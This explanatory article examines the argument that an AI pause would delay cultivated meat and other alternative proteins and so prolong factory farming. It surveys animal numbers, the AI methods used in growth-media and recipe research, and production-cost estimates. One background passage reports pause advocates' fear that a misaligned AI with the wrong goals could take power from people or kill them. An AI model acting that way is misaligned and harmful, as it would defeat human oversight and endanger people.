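# Faster alternative proteins and the case against an AI pause: a dispute between animal advocates and AI safety advocates

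## The dispute and its background

An AI pause is a halt or slowdown, by law or agreement, in developing the most capable general AI systems. Many people who work on AI safety want one. Alternative proteins are foods meant to replace meat, dairy and eggs, and some people who care about farmed animals hope that AI will soon make them cheap. This leads to an argument against a pause, which is that if meat without animals depends on AI, delaying AI would keep animal farms open longer. The simplest version of the argument has six steps.

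1. Progress in AI speeds up research on alternative proteins.
2. Slow research is the main thing holding these products back, so faster research brings good, cheap ones to market sooner.
3. Once they are good and cheap, people buy them in place of animal products, and farms raise far fewer animals.
4. A pause would stop the AI progress that step 1 relies on.
5. So each year of pause means another year of factory farming.
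6. That harm outweighs whatever good a pause would do.

Steps 1 to 4 are claims about laboratories, factories, shoppers and laws, and step 5 requires all of them to be almost entirely true. If AI speeds up the research but factories still take ten years to build, or if a pause doesn't affect the AI models that protein researchers use, then a one-year pause delays alternative proteins by less than a year. The pass-through is the number of years alternative proteins are delayed for each year that AI development is paused. The plain argument assumes a pass-through of one. Step 6 is a different kind of claim because it weighs one harm against another, and a person could accept steps 1 to 5 and still want the pause.

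### Factory farming and its scale

The term "factory farm" has no settled definition. *Factory farming*, a guide by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, applies it to farms that keep many animals in a small space and in generally poor conditions. Typical examples are sheds holding tens of thousands of chickens and crates in which a sow cannot turn round.

People slaughtered more than 85.4 billion land animals in 2023, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses United Nations data. The total rose by about 1.5 billion, or 1.79%, from 2022, about twice as fast as the human population. Small birds account for most of the increase. Faunalytics counts 4.2 billion ducks slaughtered in 2024, while the slaughter of cows in Europe is falling. The official totals are too low because they omit male chicks, which the egg industry kills because they will never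 lay eggs, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*.

The number of animals alive at one time is much smaller than the number slaughtered each year, because most of them do not live long. Anthis and Anthis (2019) estimate it at around 31 billion land animals in *Global farmed & factory farmed animals estimates*. Dividing that by the yearly slaughter gives an average life of four or five months. A year's delay in replacing farmed chicken means another year's worth of deaths, but measuring time spent in cages requires starting from the number of animals alive on a given day.

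Farmed fish outnumber farmed land animals, though by an uncertain margin. Anthis and Anthis estimate that 38.8 to 215.9 billion fish are alive on farms at any time, and Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory farmed* uses a central figure of 111 billion. Anthis and Anthis judge that virtually all farmed fish live in factory farms, compared with 74% of farmed land animals. They warn that the 74% figure relies on an older source whose methods are unclear.

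80,000 Hours estimates that 120 to 210 billion farmed vertebrates are alive at any time. Including shrimp, insects and other invertebrates raises the total to between 350 and 700 billion, though the evidence that invertebrates feel pain is weaker. Invertebrate numbers are also growing fastest. *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, projects that the number of animals slaughtered each year will rise as much as fourfold between 2023 and 2033, when invertebrates will make up 95% of the deaths. A growth rate of about 2% a year is therefore right for land animals but far too low for the total if shrimp and insects are counted.

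### Three kinds of alternative protein

Plant-based products are the oldest and simplest kind of alternative protein. Manufacturers process protein from soy, peas or wheat to resemble burgers, sausages or milk. Supermarkets in most rich countries stock them.

Fermented products come from microbes. Sometimes the microbe itself is the food, as with the fungus in some meat-free mince. In precision fermentation, engineers insert the gene for an animal protein into a yeast or another microbe, feed it sugar in a tank, and filter out the protein it makes. This can produce milk or egg protein without a cow or hen. The method is proven, since cheesemakers have used an enzyme made this way for decades, but making protein in bulk at the price of ordinary food is harder.

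Most of the argument about AI concerns cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in tanks. *Shaping the Future Plate* (Neveceralova, Raschmanova and colleagues, 2026) describes how the process often starts with a biopsy from an animal already destined for slaughter. Technicians put the cells in a bioreactor, a tank that keeps temperature, oxygen and acidity steady. There the cells are bathed in a growth medium, a liquid containing nutrients and signalling proteins that prompt them to divide. When there are enough cells, technicians harvest them and shape them into food, often with plant ingredients mixed in. For years the medium was a large part of the cost, and it commonly contained serum from the blood of unborn calves, even though the product was meant to spare animals.

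Diners can now buy cultivated meat in small amounts. In November 2026, Upside Foods began supplying restaurants, corporate campuses and university dining halls in California, its home state, with a chicken product that combines cultivated cells with soy protein, pea fibre and olive oil. In *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch* (Ataman, 2026), Upside's chief executive, Uma Valeti, said the price to these buyers was comparable to that of premium organic chicken. He credited cheaper cell nutrients and a serum-free medium. VegNews' *You Can Now Order $19 Lab-Grown Korean Fried Chicken Starting This Week* reported that the product was on eight menus, with dishes starting at $12.

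That is real progress. Friedrich (2026), in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, recalls tasting Valeti's chicken in 2016, when two guests got half a nugget each and the meal cost, by his guess, about $15,000. But premium organic chicken costs much more than ordinary chicken, so Upside has not reached price parity, the point at which an alternative costs no more than the animal product it replaces. Upside also produces very little. The company says its 20,000-litre tanks can produce more than a million pounds a year, but the world eats roughly a million tonnes of meat a day, so a million pounds would last about forty seconds.

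The business is also fragile. Florida and Texas ban cultivated meat. Upside's rival Believer Meats has gone out of business, and Harvey (2026), in *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats*, reported in June that Upside was interested in buying its empty plant. Cultivated meat is also on sale in Singapore and Israel, but Brodsky (2026), in *Lab-Grown Meat*, still calls it a novelty that costs more than many shoppers will pay. Much would therefore have to change for cultivated meat to end factory farming, and people hoping for that outcome usually look to AI to bring about the change.

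### What pause advocates want

A pause would apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its supporters mostly fear what comes after today's models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of it. Both terms are loose, which matters for animals because an AI that cheaply does a good scientist's work might leave farming laws and people's tastes mostly unchanged, while a superintelligence might change almost everything.

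Advocates of a pause worry that companies are making AI systems more capable faster than they are learning to control them. Researchers do not yet know how to make sure that a system pursues the goals its makers intended, a problem they call alignment. Pause advocates fear that a system with the wrong goals and more ability than its overseers could take power from people or kill them, and that there might be no second chance to get alignment right. They argue that slowing down would give people time to solve the problem, or to agree on rules before anyone builds such a system.

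Several organisations press for an AI pause. PauseAI and ControlAI are campaign groups, and the Future of Life Institute is an older non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology. All three endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement on keeping people in charge of AI, alongside teachers' and actors' unions and Christian groups. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, has promised to deliver the signatures on Team Human's pledge, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The pledge, promoted by popular video makers, asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements". US Senator Bernie Sanders has called for an immediate halt to advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, as Tech Times UK reported in *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). How much these demands would harm animals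 depends on what they would forbid, which differs considerably between them.

During 2026 people inside the AI companies also began calling for a slowdown. In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI firms signed a petition asking the US government to help slow development, according to ARY News' *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was among them, and in September he called on AI firms themselves to slow down, as Daily Sabah reported in *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026). Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", in a passage quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026). He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the labs share a safety standard. By late November members of Congress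 had joined the calls, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). An argument about how a pause would affect chickens would have been purely academic a few years ago, but it now bears on a policy that could be adopted.

### Who makes the argument

Hardly anyone makes the full argument in public. The hope behind steps 1 to 3 is common, but few people have concluded in print that, for the animals' sake, there should be no pause. No animal organisation appears to campaign on that position. More people may hold the view privately, but there is no movement of animal advocates against a pause.

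The hope that AI will end factory farming is most common among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many of them support work on both farm animals and AI safety. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, a post on the movement's main online forum, responded to this hope. Its author reported frequently meeting the claim that AI will "solve cultivated meat", so nobody need worry about farmed animals as long as AI does not kill everyone, but could name only one person, Matt Reardon, who had tried to defend such confidence publicly. According to a commenter who works on animal welfare, effective altruists outside animal work accept with something like Reardon's 99% certainty that AI will end factory farming, while most of those inside it see an unacceptably high risk that the farms will carry on. The post's author put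 the chance that AI will end factory farming at 32%, assuming people go on existing much as they are now.

That assumption obscures a second disagreement. Some AI safety people in the same discussion expect biological humans to become unimportant or disappear once AI is advanced enough, even if things go well. On this view, factory farming would end without cheaper alternative proteins, because minds that run on computers do not eat meat, and steps 1 to 3 would have little to do with it. A pause would still delay that end, but we could learn almost nothing from protein research about how long the delay would be.

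The best-known statement of this hope came from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He opened an interview with Lewis Bollard, who directs farm animal grants at a large foundation, by asking whether Bollard was just trying to make conditions tolerable for ten years "until AI solves this problem for us". Bollard answered that better technology could also make farming more intensive, and that even excellent substitutes would meet cultural and political resistance. Seth Ariel Green, a researcher on meat consumption who recounts the exchange in *AI does not absolve us of helping animals*, was blunter, asking whether anything has ever gone from everywhere to nowhere in ten years. Patel has also argued against a pause, objecting when Sanders called for one that it could raise the risk of an AI takeover. According to Tech Times UK's account, his case rested on that risk and had nothing to do with animals.

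Animal advocates have also expressed this hope, though more cautiously. Bollard (2023), in *What Could AI Mean for Animals?*, was pessimistic about the near term but named alternative proteins as the major opportunity from AGI, because an animal's body limits how efficient a farm can become, whereas an AI that starts from cells has much more room to improve efficiency. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, another forum post, goes further and says that AI could make cultivated meat cheaper than conventional meat within a few years. It also mentions PauseAI as a movement in which animal advocates might use their skills. Its author saw no contradiction between the two, and a person can consistently expect a benefit from AI and still think the risks come first.

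Opinion on the broader question leans slightly the other way. In March 2026 the forum held a week of debate on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". Tremlett (2026) introduced the debate in *AGI & Animals* and left AGI undefined, on the grounds that its meaning would be part of the dispute. One participant who looked at the votes saw a slight majority against the statement, with clusters at "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree" and a gap at confident agreement. The voters were a self-selected group of forum readers, so the votes are weak evidence about animal advocates at large, most of whom may have no view on AI.

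When animal groups campaign on AI, they target its use on farms. The founder of Open Paws, which builds AI tools for animal advocates, told Plant Based News in *AI Caught In 'Tug-Of-War' Between Animal Agriculture And Advocacy* that advocates must act now to prevent the widespread adoption of AI in factory farming. The founder proposed alliances with labour unions, environmental groups and small farmers. This is closer to calling for a halt to AI in one industry than to calling for faster AI development.

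Although rarely stated, the argument matters because it could become a wedge, an issue that splits people who would otherwise be allies. Animal advocates and AI safety advocates often know each other, read the same forum and apply to some of the same funders, and both ask the public to care about harms that are easy to ignore. An animal advocate who accepts steps 1 to 5 could weaken the case for a pause just by not signing calls for one. Some animal groups also hope for donations from people who have grown rich on AI, which could give them another reason not to support a pause. Opponents of a pause who have no interest in animal welfare could use the argument too. And because some animal advocates already want a pause for the animals' own sake, the wedge would also divide the animal movement.

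## What AI does in alternative protein research

The argument against a pause begins with the claim that progress in AI speeds up research on alternative proteins, which is partly true. Researchers use AI to choose what to feed cells, design proteins, get more product out of microbes and improve plant-based recipes. But most of the measured gains come from small, specialised programs, some of which run on an office computer. General-purpose models of the kind a pause would target have contributed much less so far. Several of the results also look weaker in light of what the researchers compared.

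### Choosing a growth medium

A typical growth medium contains 20 to 50 ingredients, and trying every combination of a few concentrations of each would mean testing billions of recipes. Each test uses costly ingredients and takes days because the cells need time to grow. The ingredients also interact, so an ingredient that looks useless in one recipe may help in another.

The simplest way to search for a recipe is to change one ingredient at a time. *Simple and effective serum-free medium for sustained expansion of bovine satellite cells* describes how researchers used this method to develop Beefy-9, a medium for cow muscle cells. They thought Beefy-9 was unlikely to be the best possible recipe and recommended computational methods for improving it. A more efficient approach is design of experiments, in which researchers use statistics to choose a set of recipes that covers the possibilities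 well. Its weakness is that they usually fix the whole set before seeing any results.

Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. It runs as a loop:

1. Researchers test a few varied recipes and record how well the cells grow.
2. They fit a statistical model to the results, usually one known as a Gaussian process. For any untested recipe the model gives a prediction and a margin of uncertainty, which is wide where nobody has tested anything similar.
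3. A formula scores the untested recipes by how much each might improve on the best one so far.
4. Researchers test the top-scoring recipes, add the results to the data and go back to step 2.

A common scoring formula is expected improvement. If the best growth so far is f*, and the model predicts growth μ with uncertainty σ for a new recipe, then

EI = (μ − f*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f*) / σ,

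and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve. Suppose the best medium so far scores 100. The model predicts 105 for medium A, give or take 2, and 95 for medium B, give or take 20. The expected improvement is 5.0 for A and 5.7 for B. Researchers would test B next, although it will probably turn out worse than A, because it might turn out much better.

Cosenza, Block and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective Bayesian algorithm automatically discovers low-cost high-growth serum-free media*, used a version of this method to look for a cheap medium in which mouse muscle cells would grow well. The program varied 26 ingredients or groups of ingredients. It started from 10 diverse recipes and then chose 12 batches of 15 recipes each. For 12 recipes in each batch, the team measured growth with quick dye tests after three days. Because a medium can work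 at first and fail later, they tested the other three for longer, moving the cells to fresh medium, growing them for three more days and then counting them.

One recipe produced 23% more growth than the standard medium and cost 62.5% less. The paper's text gives the cost as 62.5% of the standard medium's, but its table lists 0.09 against 0.24, and adding up the listed ingredient costs confirms the table. Nearly all the saving came from using a third as much of one growth factor, FGF2, which accounted for about four-fifths of the standard medium's cost.

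Cosenza and colleagues also tried their best media on cow muscle cells, but none kept those cells growing over several rounds. The 62.5% saving therefore applies to growing mouse cells and has not been shown for beef. The failure is also a reason to use an efficient search method, because researchers will have to search again for each new type of cell. The method does work on other cells. Narayanan, Hinckley and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating cell culture media development using Bayesian optimization-based iterative experimental design*, needed only 24 experiments to find a blend of four commercial media that kept 75–80% of human blood cells alive for three days, compared with 60% in the individual media.

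Neither team ran a conventional search alongside its own. Parsaee, Stahn and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in simulation in *A data-driven evaluation of optimization techniques in cell culture media*. They fitted models to six real sets of cell-culture results, used the models to generate simulated results, and counted how many recipes each method had to test before it found the best. Classical designs needed two to three times as many tests as Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process. The easier version of the simulation favoured Gaussian processes, because a Gaussian process had also generated the data. When the team used other kinds of model to generate the data and added noise, the advantage shrank, but Bayesian optimisation still often needed 16 to 70 tests, against 80 to 120 or more for classical designs.

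Versions that used neural networks instead of a Gaussian process did worse. Neural networks are more flexible, but that helps little with only a few dozen results to learn from. This suggests that more advanced AI won't necessarily speed up media research, although Parsaee and colleagues did not test large models that already contain knowledge of biology.

Older methods have also made progress. *A repurposing screen of 29 media mixtures* describes how Skrivergaard and colleagues screened 32 combinations on cow, pig and mouse cells, then used statistical optimisation to arrive at four essential supplements that supported growth at least as well as serum.

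### Growth factors and food proteins

Growth factors break down quickly. According to *Towards Cost-Effective and Sustainable Media Formulations for Terrestrial and Aquatic Cellular Agriculture*, almost half of a sample of FGF1, a close relative of FGF2, unfolds within an hour at body temperature. A more stable version would last longer in the tank, so producers could use less of it.

To design one, researchers start from the protein's sequence of amino acids and, if they have it, its three-dimensional structure. A program estimates which substitutions would make the folded shape more stable and produces a shortlist. The researchers then get microbes to make the shortlisted versions, heat them to see when they unfold, and check that cells still respond to them. The predictions aren't reliable enough to use without these checks. In one FGF1 project covered by the same review, bioinformatic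 analysis suggested two substitutions that made the protein much more resistant to the enzymes that digest it but no more resistant to heat.

Protein engineers had a heat-stable FGF2 by 2018, before today's AI design tools existed, and they are still improving on it. *Structure–function relationship in FGF signaling* (Baran, Koudelka and colleagues, 2026) reports new, highly stable versions and their effects on cells. Multus, which sells ingredients for growth media, credits AI with much larger changes, though this is a sales claim without published measurements to support it. The company says in *wild proteins raw materials and supply chains* that about 70% of a growth factor's sequence can change, and that redesign on this scale might be impossible without AI.

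A more ambitious approach replaces the growth factor altogether. A growth factor acts on a cell by binding to a receptor on its surface, and researchers can now design small proteins that switch a receptor on or block it. *Designed Minibinders Rewire Receptor Signaling to Enable Functional Human Myogenic Reprogramming* reports a test of such proteins on human cells that researchers were turning into muscle. The team tried the proteins one at a time, using desmin, a muscle protein, to measure success, and found two combinations of three that significantly improved the conversion. The research had a medical purpose, and nobody knows yet whether the same method would make beef cells cheaper to grow.

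Genetic engineering could get around the problem without AI. Tufts University's *Cultivated Meat Production Costs Could Fall Significantly with New Cells* (2024) describes cow muscle cells that make their own FGF, so producers would not have to buy it.

AI can also search for useful proteins that already exist in nature. Mayonnaise, ice cream and plant-based milk need an emulsifier, which keeps oil and water mixed. The milk protein beta-casein does this well because part of its chain clings to the oil while the rest extends into the water. *Data-driven pipeline enables discovery of plant protein surfactants* (Sridharan, Ettelaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for plant proteins that behave the same way. The team, based mainly at the University of Leeds, filtered a public database of 250 million proteins down to 1,950 well-documented ones from plants. A physics calculation of how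 each would lie on an oily surface produced results for 1,858. A clustering program sorted these results by shape, and 787 had beta-casein's two-part arrangement. The team then used a machine-learning classifier to find which features mattered most, and ranked the 787 by similarity to beta-casein.

News reports that AI had found nearly 800 plant emulsifiers came from this study, in which 787 proteins, or 42% of the candidates, passed a filter. The team tested two of them in the laboratory, legumin B from peas and patatin from potatoes, which ranked highly and were available in quantity. Both lowered the tension between oil and water as far as beta-casein did, but their droplets varied more in size and tended to clump. A sunflower protein that had scored badly failed to make a stable emulsion, as predicted. However, the team had first unfolded the pea and potato proteins with urea and another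 chemical, because the calculation treats proteins as floppy chains. Food manufacturers wouldn't do this, and untreated proteins might behave differently.

Sridharan and colleagues also relied mainly on the physics calculation to sort the proteins. They tried a protein language model, an AI system that learns patterns from huge numbers of sequences, but it could not pick out the two-part proteins. NAPIC, the centre behind the research, still credited AI in its headline, *AI identifies hundreds of promising plant proteins for sustainable food ingredients*. The article says the approach could save years of trial and error. That is plausible, since nobody could test thousands of plant proteins by hand, but the study didn't measure time saved.

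### Microbes and fermentation

Precision fermentation involves a similar search, because a microbe's output depends on what it eats and when. Narayanan and colleagues also applied Bayesian optimisation to a yeast that companies use to make food proteins. The program could vary the amount of glycerol the yeast received while growing, the amount of methanol it received while making protein, and the type and amount of an extra carbon source, chosen from 19 options. The team measured how much protein the cultures produced per unit of yeast and compared the results with those from two standard feeding recipes.

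Output of a coronavirus protein fragment rose 2.5 times over both standard recipes. Output of human serum albumin, a blood protein, doubled compared with one recipe and rose by half compared with the other. Output of an antibody used against cancer rose threefold over one recipe, with no statistically significant gain over the other. None of the three is a food protein, and the cultures were small.

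The paper also reports that the method used 3 to 30 times fewer experiments than conventional designs. The team calculated how many experiments the conventional designs would need but did not run them. The upper end of the range is generous, because conventional designs grow so large when there are many options that a laboratory would probably cut them down. Each protein also needed a different feed, so a company would have to repeat the search for every new product.

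Other groups have adapted the loop to related problems. *Optimisation of surfactin yield in Bacillus using data-efficient active learning* applies it to bacteria that produce a natural detergent, and *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) keeps a human expert involved in choosing the experiments. In principle the loop could also choose changes to the microbe's genes, but Narayanan and colleagues changed only the feed, so their gains don't show whether it can engineer better strains.

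### Recipes for taste and texture

Plant-based foods pose an easier experimental problem. A cook can make a burger in minutes, and a taster can judge it straight away.

Tac, Gardner and Kuhl (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers*, trained a model on 2,216 burger recipes from a cooking website. Much like an image generator, the model learns to reverse the gradual scrambling of real examples, and can then turn random noise into new recipes. One part of the model picks from 146 ingredients and another sets the quantities. The team generated a million recipes, scored them on nutrition, environmental impact and how popular their ingredient combinations were, and chose five to cook. In a blind tasting at a restaurant, 101 people rated the five burgers and a Big Mac out of seven.

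The study's headline result is that AI-designed burgers matched or beat the Big Mac, but the two that beat it on some measures both contained beef. A blend of beef and mushroom did about as well as the Big Mac but had a slightly higher environmental impact. The two burgers without meat scored lower for overall liking (4.8 for the mushroom burger and 3.8 for the bean burger, compared with 5.3 for the Big Mac), and half the tasters described the bean burger as dry. A model that learns what people like from mostly meat recipes will tend to be good at suggesting meat.

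In *Generative AI enables human-centered design of sustainable plant-based foods*, Tac and Kuhl (2026) tried to correct this by adding 469 plant-based recipes to the training data. They cooked six new burgers and served them in a San Francisco restaurant to 101 people, none of them vegetarian or vegan. This time the mushroom burger scored 5.3, the same as the Big Mac. The others ranged from 4.6 for chickpea to 3.1 for a savoury oat burger.

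The mushroom result is encouraging, especially because the tasters eat meat. But the Big Mac's score came from the earlier tasting, with different people, and an executive chef had adjusted the quantities in the AI's recipes. Neither study included a plant-based burger that a chef had devised without AI, so neither can show that AI produces recipes that are better or ready sooner. Neither study covered price.

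The Food Intelligence Lab compared its AI system with a professional food scientist. Food System Innovations launched the lab in June 2026, with $2 million from the Bezos Earth Fund, to develop open models and datasets for sustainable proteins. The lab and the company Proxy Foods AI built a system that combines Bayesian optimisation with an AI agent acting as a food scientist, and used it to improve a plant-based Greek-style yogurt. Ten rounds of changes over five days improved the yogurt's sensory performance by 29%. It matched dairy yogurt for consistency, creaminess and tanginess but did not match it on a fourth quality. The system scored 0.992, while the food scientist, given the same amount of time, scored 0.850.

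Those results were measured, but they come from a press release and cover one product and one human competitor. The head of Proxy Foods hopes eventually to do 90% of development on a computer, which is an ambition rather than evidence.

### The shortage of shared data

Protein designers can draw on public databases of hundreds of millions of sequences, but researchers who work on growth media have nothing comparable. Parsaee and colleagues found no public dataset on growth media for any cell line from an animal that people commonly eat, so they had to use results from rat muscle, human blood cells and a human cancer line. Such substitutes can be unreliable, as the mouse recipes were when they failed on cow cells.

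Companies probably hold much of the missing data. A cultivated meat firm's cell lines, media recipes and records from its tanks are a large part of its value to investors, so it has little reason to publish them. Firms are even less likely to publish failed experiments, although a model can learn as much from them as from successes. As a result, each firm trains its models on its own small dataset and repeats mistakes that others have already made.

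Pythag Tech raised $4.25 million in October 2026 for a platform in which AI models choose laboratory experiments on growth media, cell lines and bioprocessing. The results go into a private dataset that is used to improve the models, and the company plans to license the resulting production methods to food companies. Pythag describes its dataset as the most diverse and highest quality in the industry. But Protein Production Technology's *Pythag Tech raises US$4.25 million to tackle cultivated meat's production costs* pointed out that the company had not disclosed the dataset's size, the range of cells in it, or any measured reduction in costs. The approach is sensible and resembles methods that have worked for academic groups, but there are no public results yet by which to judge it.

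Some groups are trying to fill the gap by sharing data openly. Ng, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Growth factor thermostability dataset derived from experimental and computational approaches*, published 513 melting temperatures, the points at which growth factors unfold. They measured ten proteins themselves and took the rest from published papers. In their tests, tuna FGF2 unfolded at 66.0°C and human FGF2 at 58.6°C, so choosing a different species' version can give a more stable protein without any redesign. Ng and colleagues argue that firms could share such measurements without revealing trade secrets, and would save money by not repeating one another's tests. Data on which media make cow or chicken cells grow would help most, but it is much closer to a trade secret.

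The Food Intelligence Lab plans to combine instrument readings of texture and acidity with ratings from NECTAR, which runs taste panels on alternative proteins. This is easier than gathering data on cultivated meat production, because anyone can buy a plant-based sausage and measure it without access to a company's bioreactors. Open data will therefore probably come sooner for plant-based food than for cultivated meat, even though people place most of their hopes for AI in cultivated meat.

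### What general AI adds

Most of these results came from programs that each do one job. Cosenza and colleagues ran theirs on a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. General models have so far helped mainly with the work around the experiments, such as reading, planning and suggesting changes.

Ng and colleagues used a language model to collect melting temperatures from published papers and checked the results by hand. Of the 321 values it extracted, 292 were correct and 19 did not appear in the papers. It also missed 95 values, about a quarter of those it should have found. The team still saved effort, but they could not have published the list without checking every row. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes than the 2025 models the team used.

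The best measurement of AI's help with planning is older. *What can large language models do for sustainable food?* (2025) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, on planning experiments to improve a plant-based protein product. Twenty specialists judged plans by the model and by a fellow specialist without knowing which was which. They estimated that working with the model would save them 45% of their time, compared with 22% for the human colleague. These are guesses about time saved on planning, and nobody timed an actual project. Today's models are far more capable, so the 45% figure may now be too low.

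The Food Intelligence Lab has also tested whether AI can replace tasters. Given pairs of products, the best model correctly picked the one closer to the animal version 66.1% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the median panellist. Guessing would score 50%, so neither is very good, but the model costs much less to use.

General models may help most when researchers combine them with the specialised ones. A Gaussian process starts with no information about biology, so a language model that has learned a great deal of it from textbooks and papers could help by ruling out hopeless recipes before anyone tests them. *FGSS-BO* (2026) is one attempt to guide Bayesian optimisation with a language model, and the yogurt system is another. No AI agent in these tests ran a cell-culture project from start to finish. Such an agent might plan much better experiments than people do, but it would still have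 to wait for the cells to grow.

### How much faster or cheaper

| Study | Gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Cosenza and colleagues | Medium 62.5% cheaper, with 23% more growth | A standard medium, on mouse cells |
| Parsaee and colleagues | Half to two-thirds fewer tests | Classical designs, in simulation |
| Narayanan and colleagues | 1.5 to 3 times the protein, with no clear gain in one case | Two standard feeds for yeast |
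| Food System Innovations | Yogurt 29% better in five days | The yogurt before the changes |
| *What can large language models do for sustainable food?* | 45% of time saved, by experts' estimates | 22% with a human colleague |

Multiplying these gains together, or adding every other hoped-for saving, would overstate the total saving because several of them reduce the same cost. A recipe with less FGF2, an FGF2 that lasts longer and cells that make their own FGF all reduce spending on FGF2. If FGF2 became free, the recipe that Cosenza and colleagues found would save only about a seventh as much money as it does now.

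Running fewer tests does not always save time, either. Bayesian optimisation needs the results of one batch before it can choose the next. Cosenza and colleagues ran 12 batches, each with a six-day test, so they needed at least 72 days of cell growth. A laboratory with enough staff and equipment could run every recipe in a classical design at once and finish in a week or two, at greater expense. For a small company that can't afford this, the AI method saves both time and money, while for a large one it may save mostly money. None of these studies measured the cost of a kilogram of finished food, which also depends on the factory.

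## Production costs and factory building

A cheaper growth medium helps animals only if it lowers the price of cultivated meat, and companies also have to pay for tanks, clean buildings, energy and staff. Published costs are easy to misread because some are for pure cells and others are for finished products. If a company mixes cells that cost $25 a kilogram with an equal weight of plant protein at $3 a kilogram, the mixture costs $14 a kilogram. Upside's chicken also mixes cells with plant ingredients, so readers can't infer the cost of the cells from its price.

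### What a kilogram of cells costs

In *Scale-up economics for cultured meat*, Humbird (2021), a chemical engineer, estimated the cost of growing cells in a large plant that nobody has built. Funding for the analysis came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Bollard directs farm animal grants, rather than from the meat industry. The plant would have 24 production tanks of 20,000 litres each, cost $328 million to build, and produce 6,800 tonnes of cells a year at $37 a kilogram. About $22 of that pays for the medium (mostly amino acids), $3 for filters, energy and labour, and $12 for the plant itself.

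Humbird got the $12 by treating the building cost as a loan. A company that borrows at interest rate i and repays over n years pays a fraction i / (1 − (1 + i)^−n) of the building cost each year. At 7.5% over ten years that is about 15%, and maintenance and insurance add 9%. The total is 24% of $328 million a year, or about $12 a kilogram when spread over 6.8 million kilograms. These costs don't fall when sales are poor, so a plant that ran at half capacity would have to recover $23 from each kilogram.

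Some of the building cost goes towards keeping the factory sterile. Bacteria multiply much faster than animal cells, and cells in a tank have no immune system, so one contaminant can ruin a batch. Humbird therefore put the production tanks in a $40 million clean room. The Unjournal's *Workshop: Cultured Meat Cost Trajectories*, a background paper from a group that organises public reviews of research, cites a 2024 industry survey in which 11.2% of cultivated meat batches failed through contamination. The rate rose to 19.5% at commercial scale, compared with about 3.2% in drug manufacturing. If a failed batch costs as much as a good one, a 19.5% failure rate raises the cost per kilogram sold by about a quarter.

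Some of Humbird's assumptions were generous. Ordinary cells release ammonia, which in his simulation stopped their growth at 7 grams of cells per litre. He assumed that researchers would develop more efficient cells that could reach 110 grams per litre. He also calculated that replacing purified amino acids with a hydrolysate, a cheap mixture made by digesting soy protein, would cut the total cost to $22 a kilogram, although no hydrolysate good enough to do this existed. He chose $25 a kilogram as a rough limit on what the cells could cost in an affordable product, and thought this would mean a supermarket price of at least $50 a kilogram.

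### Why newer estimates are lower

In 2025 the investment firm Lever VC published a report claiming that companies had proved Humbird "spectacularly wrong". According to AgFunderNews' *The death of cultivated meat has been greatly exaggerated*, the firm put the cost of cells at $10 to $15 a kilogram, and below $10 at a few companies. Lever VC owns stakes in several cultivated meat companies, including Upside, so it benefits if other investors believe the report. Its managing partner, Nick Cooney, said confidentiality agreements prevented it from publishing the companies' data. Without that data, outsiders can't check what the $10 to $15 includes.

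Lever VC also reported that many companies pay $1 or less for a litre of medium. Humbird replied that the price per litre means little without knowing how many litres it takes to grow a kilogram of cells. The Unjournal calculates that at $1 a litre, the medium for a kilogram of cells costs about $33 if the cells reach 30 grams per litre, and $10 if they reach 100 grams. But denser cultures tend to need a richer, more expensive medium.

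Protein Report's *The Case for Cultured Meat Has Changed* (2025) describes companies reaching cell densities of 60 to 90 grams per litre, above what it presents as Humbird's ceiling of 60. This claim is weaker than it looks, because that ceiling applied to tanks supplied with ordinary air. His $37 estimate was for tanks supplied with nearly pure oxygen, and it already assumed 110 grams per litre.

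Better evidence against Humbird's estimate comes from the price of amino acids. In December 2025 the Good Food Institute (GFI), a non-profit that promotes alternative proteins, published an analysis based on quotes from suppliers. According to The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary & Notes* (2026), the quotes were between a tenth and half of the prices Humbird had projected. Using them in his model lowers the total from $37 to between $20 and $28. This may be the largest single correction to his estimate, and it requires no new technology.

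GFI also disputes the cost of the plant. Engineers often estimate this cost by multiplying the price of the bare equipment. GFI's *Preliminary review of technical assumptions within the Humbird analysis* argues that Humbird's multiplier of 6.6 is too high. Other analysts suggested 3 to 5. A multiplier of 4 would reduce the plant's cost from $12 to about $7 per kilogram of cells. With the cheaper amino acids as well, cells would cost $15 to $23 a kilogram, which makes the top of Lever VC's range believable without any breakthrough.

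Another optimistic analysis, by Pasitka and colleagues in 2024, drew on experiments at Believer Meats and projected a cost of about $6 a pound, or $14 a kilogram, for a product made half from plants. The cells alone came to between $22 and $25 a kilogram, close to Humbird's figure with hydrolysate. Believer Meats closed in December 2025, though a company can fail for lack of funding even if its cost projections are sound.

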